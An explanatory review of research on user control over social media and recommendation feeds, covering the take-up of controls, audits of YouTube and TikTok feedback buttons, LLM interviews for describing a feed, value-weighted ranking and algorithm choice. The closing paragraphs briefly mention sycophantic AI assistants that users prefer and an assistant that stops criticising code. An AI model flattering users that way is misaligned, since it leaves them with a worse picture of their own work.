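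Few people use tools that limit their time on an app. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared the risk reports that Meta and TikTok publish under European law with internal documents from American lawsuits. Often, fewer than 2% of users under 18 had adopted tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. The companies' own choices may partly explain the failure, since TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. The 2% figure is a poor guide to how many people would adjust their recommendations, because these tools don't change what a feed shows and much of the evidence comes from people who are suing the companies.

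Volunteers with prominent controls use them much more. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) gave 22 people a film recommender for 53 days and let them switch between a personalised list and one with a wider mix of genres. They changed their settings 248 times in total, or about once every five days per person. But they had joined a study of user control, so most people would probably change their settings less often.

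Good public figures are lacking on how often people switch to a feed without profiling, the option that matters most in European law. In August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to study this, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026).

### Whether the buttons work

Two older studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions about the same button. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) recruited 22,722 volunteers for Mozilla's *Does this button work?* and added a "Stop Recommending" button to each suggested video in their browsers. Pressing it triggered one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random. The researchers then checked whether YouTube kept recommending similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, but "Dislike" prevented only 12% and "Not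 interested" 11%.

Liu and colleagues set up automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then repeatedly used a single method to try to get rid of that topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage. No method had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video.

Both results can be right. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected the topic and did not go back to watching it. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as they liked, and some may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. The button seems to work for someone who is persistent and consistent, but people are often neither. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, users thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, which matches Mozilla's ranking.

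A recent audit of TikTok tested what happens when someone stops being consistent. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to copy one account's viewing history to others, so that several accounts could start out alike and then behave differently. They began with accounts that had watched a lot of cooking videos:

| What the account did next | Cooking videos in its feed |
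|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The button therefore worked well, although users have to find it in the Share menu or press and hold on a video. Even so, 4.75% is nearly ten cooking videos in every 200. An account with no history gets about as many, but a user who wanted none might think the button was broken. In the interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants had marked posts as "Not interested", more than had used any other form of explicit feedback. Some complained that platforms responded slowly or poorly.

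Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts began watching it again while others kept rejecting it. The topic returned in 5 of the 15 tests when the account had used the button, and in 11 when it had only skipped the videos. This helps someone who has rediscovered cooking, but it also means that someone trying to give up betting may be shown more of it after a relapse. The accounts that resumed watching a topic watched every video they received on it, so the tests can't show whether a single lapse would be enough to bring it back.

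A platform can also undo a choice without any change in the user's behaviour. Fabbri describes how Facebook and Instagram let Europeans choose a feed not based on profiling but returned them to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to keep users' choices. The court said that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

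Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026. An appeal court upheld the order in March, and Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The case also shows why low take-up is hard to interpret. If an app keeps cancelling a setting, the number of people who have it switched on will understate how many wanted it.

### Finding the gaps in a description

A working control is of little use to people who can't describe what they want. Popowski and colleagues tested whether an interview would help. They asked 400 Americans to choose a type of feed, such as sports or local news, and describe the posts they wanted to see. To help people write better descriptions, they randomly assigned half to answer a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics, and qualities such as tone. The other half got written advice to think about the same things and tried again on their own.

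The system built a feed of Bluesky posts from each description, and participants compared their two feeds without labels, rating the top 20 posts in each. These are the percentages who preferred each feed:

| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| After written advice | 33 | 37 | 28 |

The second row is important because everyone wrote their own description first. Those who then got only advice hardly improved on it, which suggests that extra time to think doesn't explain the improvement after interviews. The interview feeds also had more posts that participants liked (56%, compared with 50% in their original feeds) and fewer that they disliked (22%, down from 28%).

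One participant asked for live game updates, scores, injury reports and trade rumours, but did not name a sport. When the interviewer asked which sports, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and the UFC, a mixed martial arts league. The original feed had been mostly about soccer. Another participant wanted news of "my community", and the interviewer had to ask where that was. Both knew what they wanted, but left out a detail so obvious to them that they did not think to write it down.

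More detail did not always help. Some people found their interview feeds repetitive, and one Star Wars fan got posts that had nothing to do with Star Wars. Popowski and colleagues think that when few posts match the main request, extra requests about tone or style can push the ranking towards irrelevant posts. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for posts that did not exist.

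The interview may also have made people harder to please. Participants who did the interview rated posts in their original feeds lower than those who had only received advice. This could be good if they had learned what they wanted, or bad if they had become dissatisfied with posts they would otherwise have enjoyed.

### Ranking posts by a user's values

People can also steer a feed by values instead of topics. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as caring, tradition and wealth. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The user gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranked posts by the sum of their weighted scores, much as an ordinary feed sums the weighted chances of likes and replies.

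Suppose Ana gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3. One that scores 1 for caring and 6 for wealth gets 1 − 3 = −2, so it appears much lower.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by their values from one in X's order. They showed participants the two versions side by side, using posts from each person's own X feed. In the first experiment, 141 people saw feeds ranked by one value that a questionnaire had shown to be important to them, and they picked the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several, 61.5%.

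Guessing would be right half the time, so these figures overstate how often people recognised the feed. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't recognise it, they recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment. In the second, they recognised it in about 45% of trials after moving one slider and 23% after moving several. More sliders let people express more of what they care about, but make it harder to tell whether the system has done what they asked.

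People's accuracy also depended on the value. In the first experiment, they recognised a feed ranked by "caring" in about 90% of cases, but did no better than chance with one ranked by "respect", which the system defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others. Kind posts are easier to spot than the absence of upsetting ones.

People seemed to set the sliders sensibly. Of the 47 who could move all 19 sliders, nearly 94% chose weights that were positively correlated with their own values, although the average correlation was only 0.39. Some of the difference between weights and values may be deliberate, since a person can value tradition without wanting to read about it often.

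### Choosing between unlabelled algorithms

On Bluesky, for example, users can choose a feed that someone else has built instead of describing the one they want. To choose well, they have to judge which algorithm serves them better. Researchers can't easily test this on a real platform because they rarely know what each user wants or what each algorithm is designed to achieve. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) solved both problems by recommending gambles instead of posts.

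Schleef first measured how much risk each of 284 Americans was willing to take, by asking how large a guaranteed payment would have to be for them to prefer it to a 50% chance of $10. Participants then played 20 rounds, each time choosing from a list of ten gambles that could pay $0, $5 or $10. For ten rounds, an algorithm ranked the gambles only by how well they suited that person. For the other ten, a biased algorithm also favoured gambles that would cost a company less to pay out. A cautious person, for example, saw safe gambles with low average payouts at the top of the biased list. With the biased algorithm, people chose gambles worth about $0.70 less on average.

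Participants then received $1, which they could spend to influence which algorithm they would get for ten more rounds. Even odds were free, and each extra percentage point in favour of one algorithm cost two cents. On average they spent a net 14 cents on the better algorithm, enough to raise its chances from 50% to 57%, but what each person paid was largely unrelated to how much they stood to gain.

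The main obstacle was probably a lack of information. The algorithms were labelled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", so people had to work out from their own choices which one was better. They noticed a difference, because they picked the top gamble 45% of the time with the better algorithm and 21% with the biased one. Saving time might have made the better algorithm's advantage more obvious, but people took about 18 seconds per choice with either.

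Bidding low was reasonable in itself. Only one of the last ten rounds could count towards a participant's payment, so moving from even odds to certainty would have gained a typical person about $0.35 (half of $0.70) at a cost of $1. Someone who understood this would have paid nothing. Schleef concludes that simply offering a choice of algorithms may not protect consumers, and the experiment supports that conclusion for unlabelled algorithms. A fairer test of what a platform could offer would make the choice free and explain in plain words what each algorithm is designed to do.

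### Reliable news and tempting posts

Even people who know what they want may not act on it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Some posts came from reliable news sources, fact-checkers or science magazines, and others from unreliable, conspiracy or fiercely partisan pages. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types to show what they would want in an ideal feed.

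Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but had not engaged with them more than with the poor ones. Many blamed algorithms that put engagement ahead of quality. That may be true of their usual feeds, but it can't explain their behaviour in the experiment, where the researchers had chosen an even mix of posts.

In an interview, each participant then designed a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They said what values the feed should reflect, ranked posts from a set of 15 and removed those they thought unsuitable. The resulting feeds put trustworthy sources near the top. They differed more from a ranking by engagement than randomly ordered feeds did.

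This supports the idea that people make better choices when they set rules for a feed than when they react to one post at a time. But the designers also had more time, had just named their values, were choosing for somebody else, and knew that a researcher was listening, any of which could have affected their choices. They might have been less strict with a feed they had to read themselves every night. Kim and colleagues also interviewed only people whose reactions differed from their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common this mismatch is.

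### Topics and challenges

None of these studies shows that people with more control are better off in the long run. Soon after people had described their feeds, Popowski and colleagues asked what they thought of them. The audits counted recommendations, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested recognition. A trial could test long-run effects by giving a random half of users an interview and working controls, then comparing the two groups' sleep, mood and knowledge of the news six months later.

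Until then, it makes sense to trust users more with some choices, such as topics, than with others. People usually know which topics they like and can see whether a control has worked. The sports fan who was tired of soccer could tell from a glance at the new feed. If a request about topics turns out badly, most of the harm normally falls on the user, who can change the request the next day.

It is harder for users to choose well how much an assistant should challenge or agree with them, because the more pleasant option may be worse for them. Over half the participants in one trial wanted to continue with the sycophantic assistant, and some students ask a chatbot for answers when they need practice.

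People may still want opposing views in their feed in principle, even if they reject them post by post. In the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, a feed built from people's opinions of individual posts lost many posts by their political opponents. In Kim and colleagues' study, the designers' feeds mixed left and right about as evenly as ranking by engagement did. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove this explanation, and people may find it easier to recommend a mixed feed to an invented person than to read one themselves.

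The film recommender provides only weak evidence about how people respond to challenge. Slokom and Bellogin found that people clicked on 65.4% of recommendations in the personalised mode and 62.1% in the mode that mixed genres. There were fewer than 2,000 recommendations in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An unfamiliar kind of film is also a milder challenge than criticism of one's own work.

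Users also find it harder to notice when a choice about how much their assistant challenges them has gone wrong. Ana will see if she asks for less football and it comes back. But if she tells her assistant to stop criticising her code, she will get fewer complaints whether or not her code has improved. To find out if it has, she would have to run her programs on a set of tests that she can't adjust.
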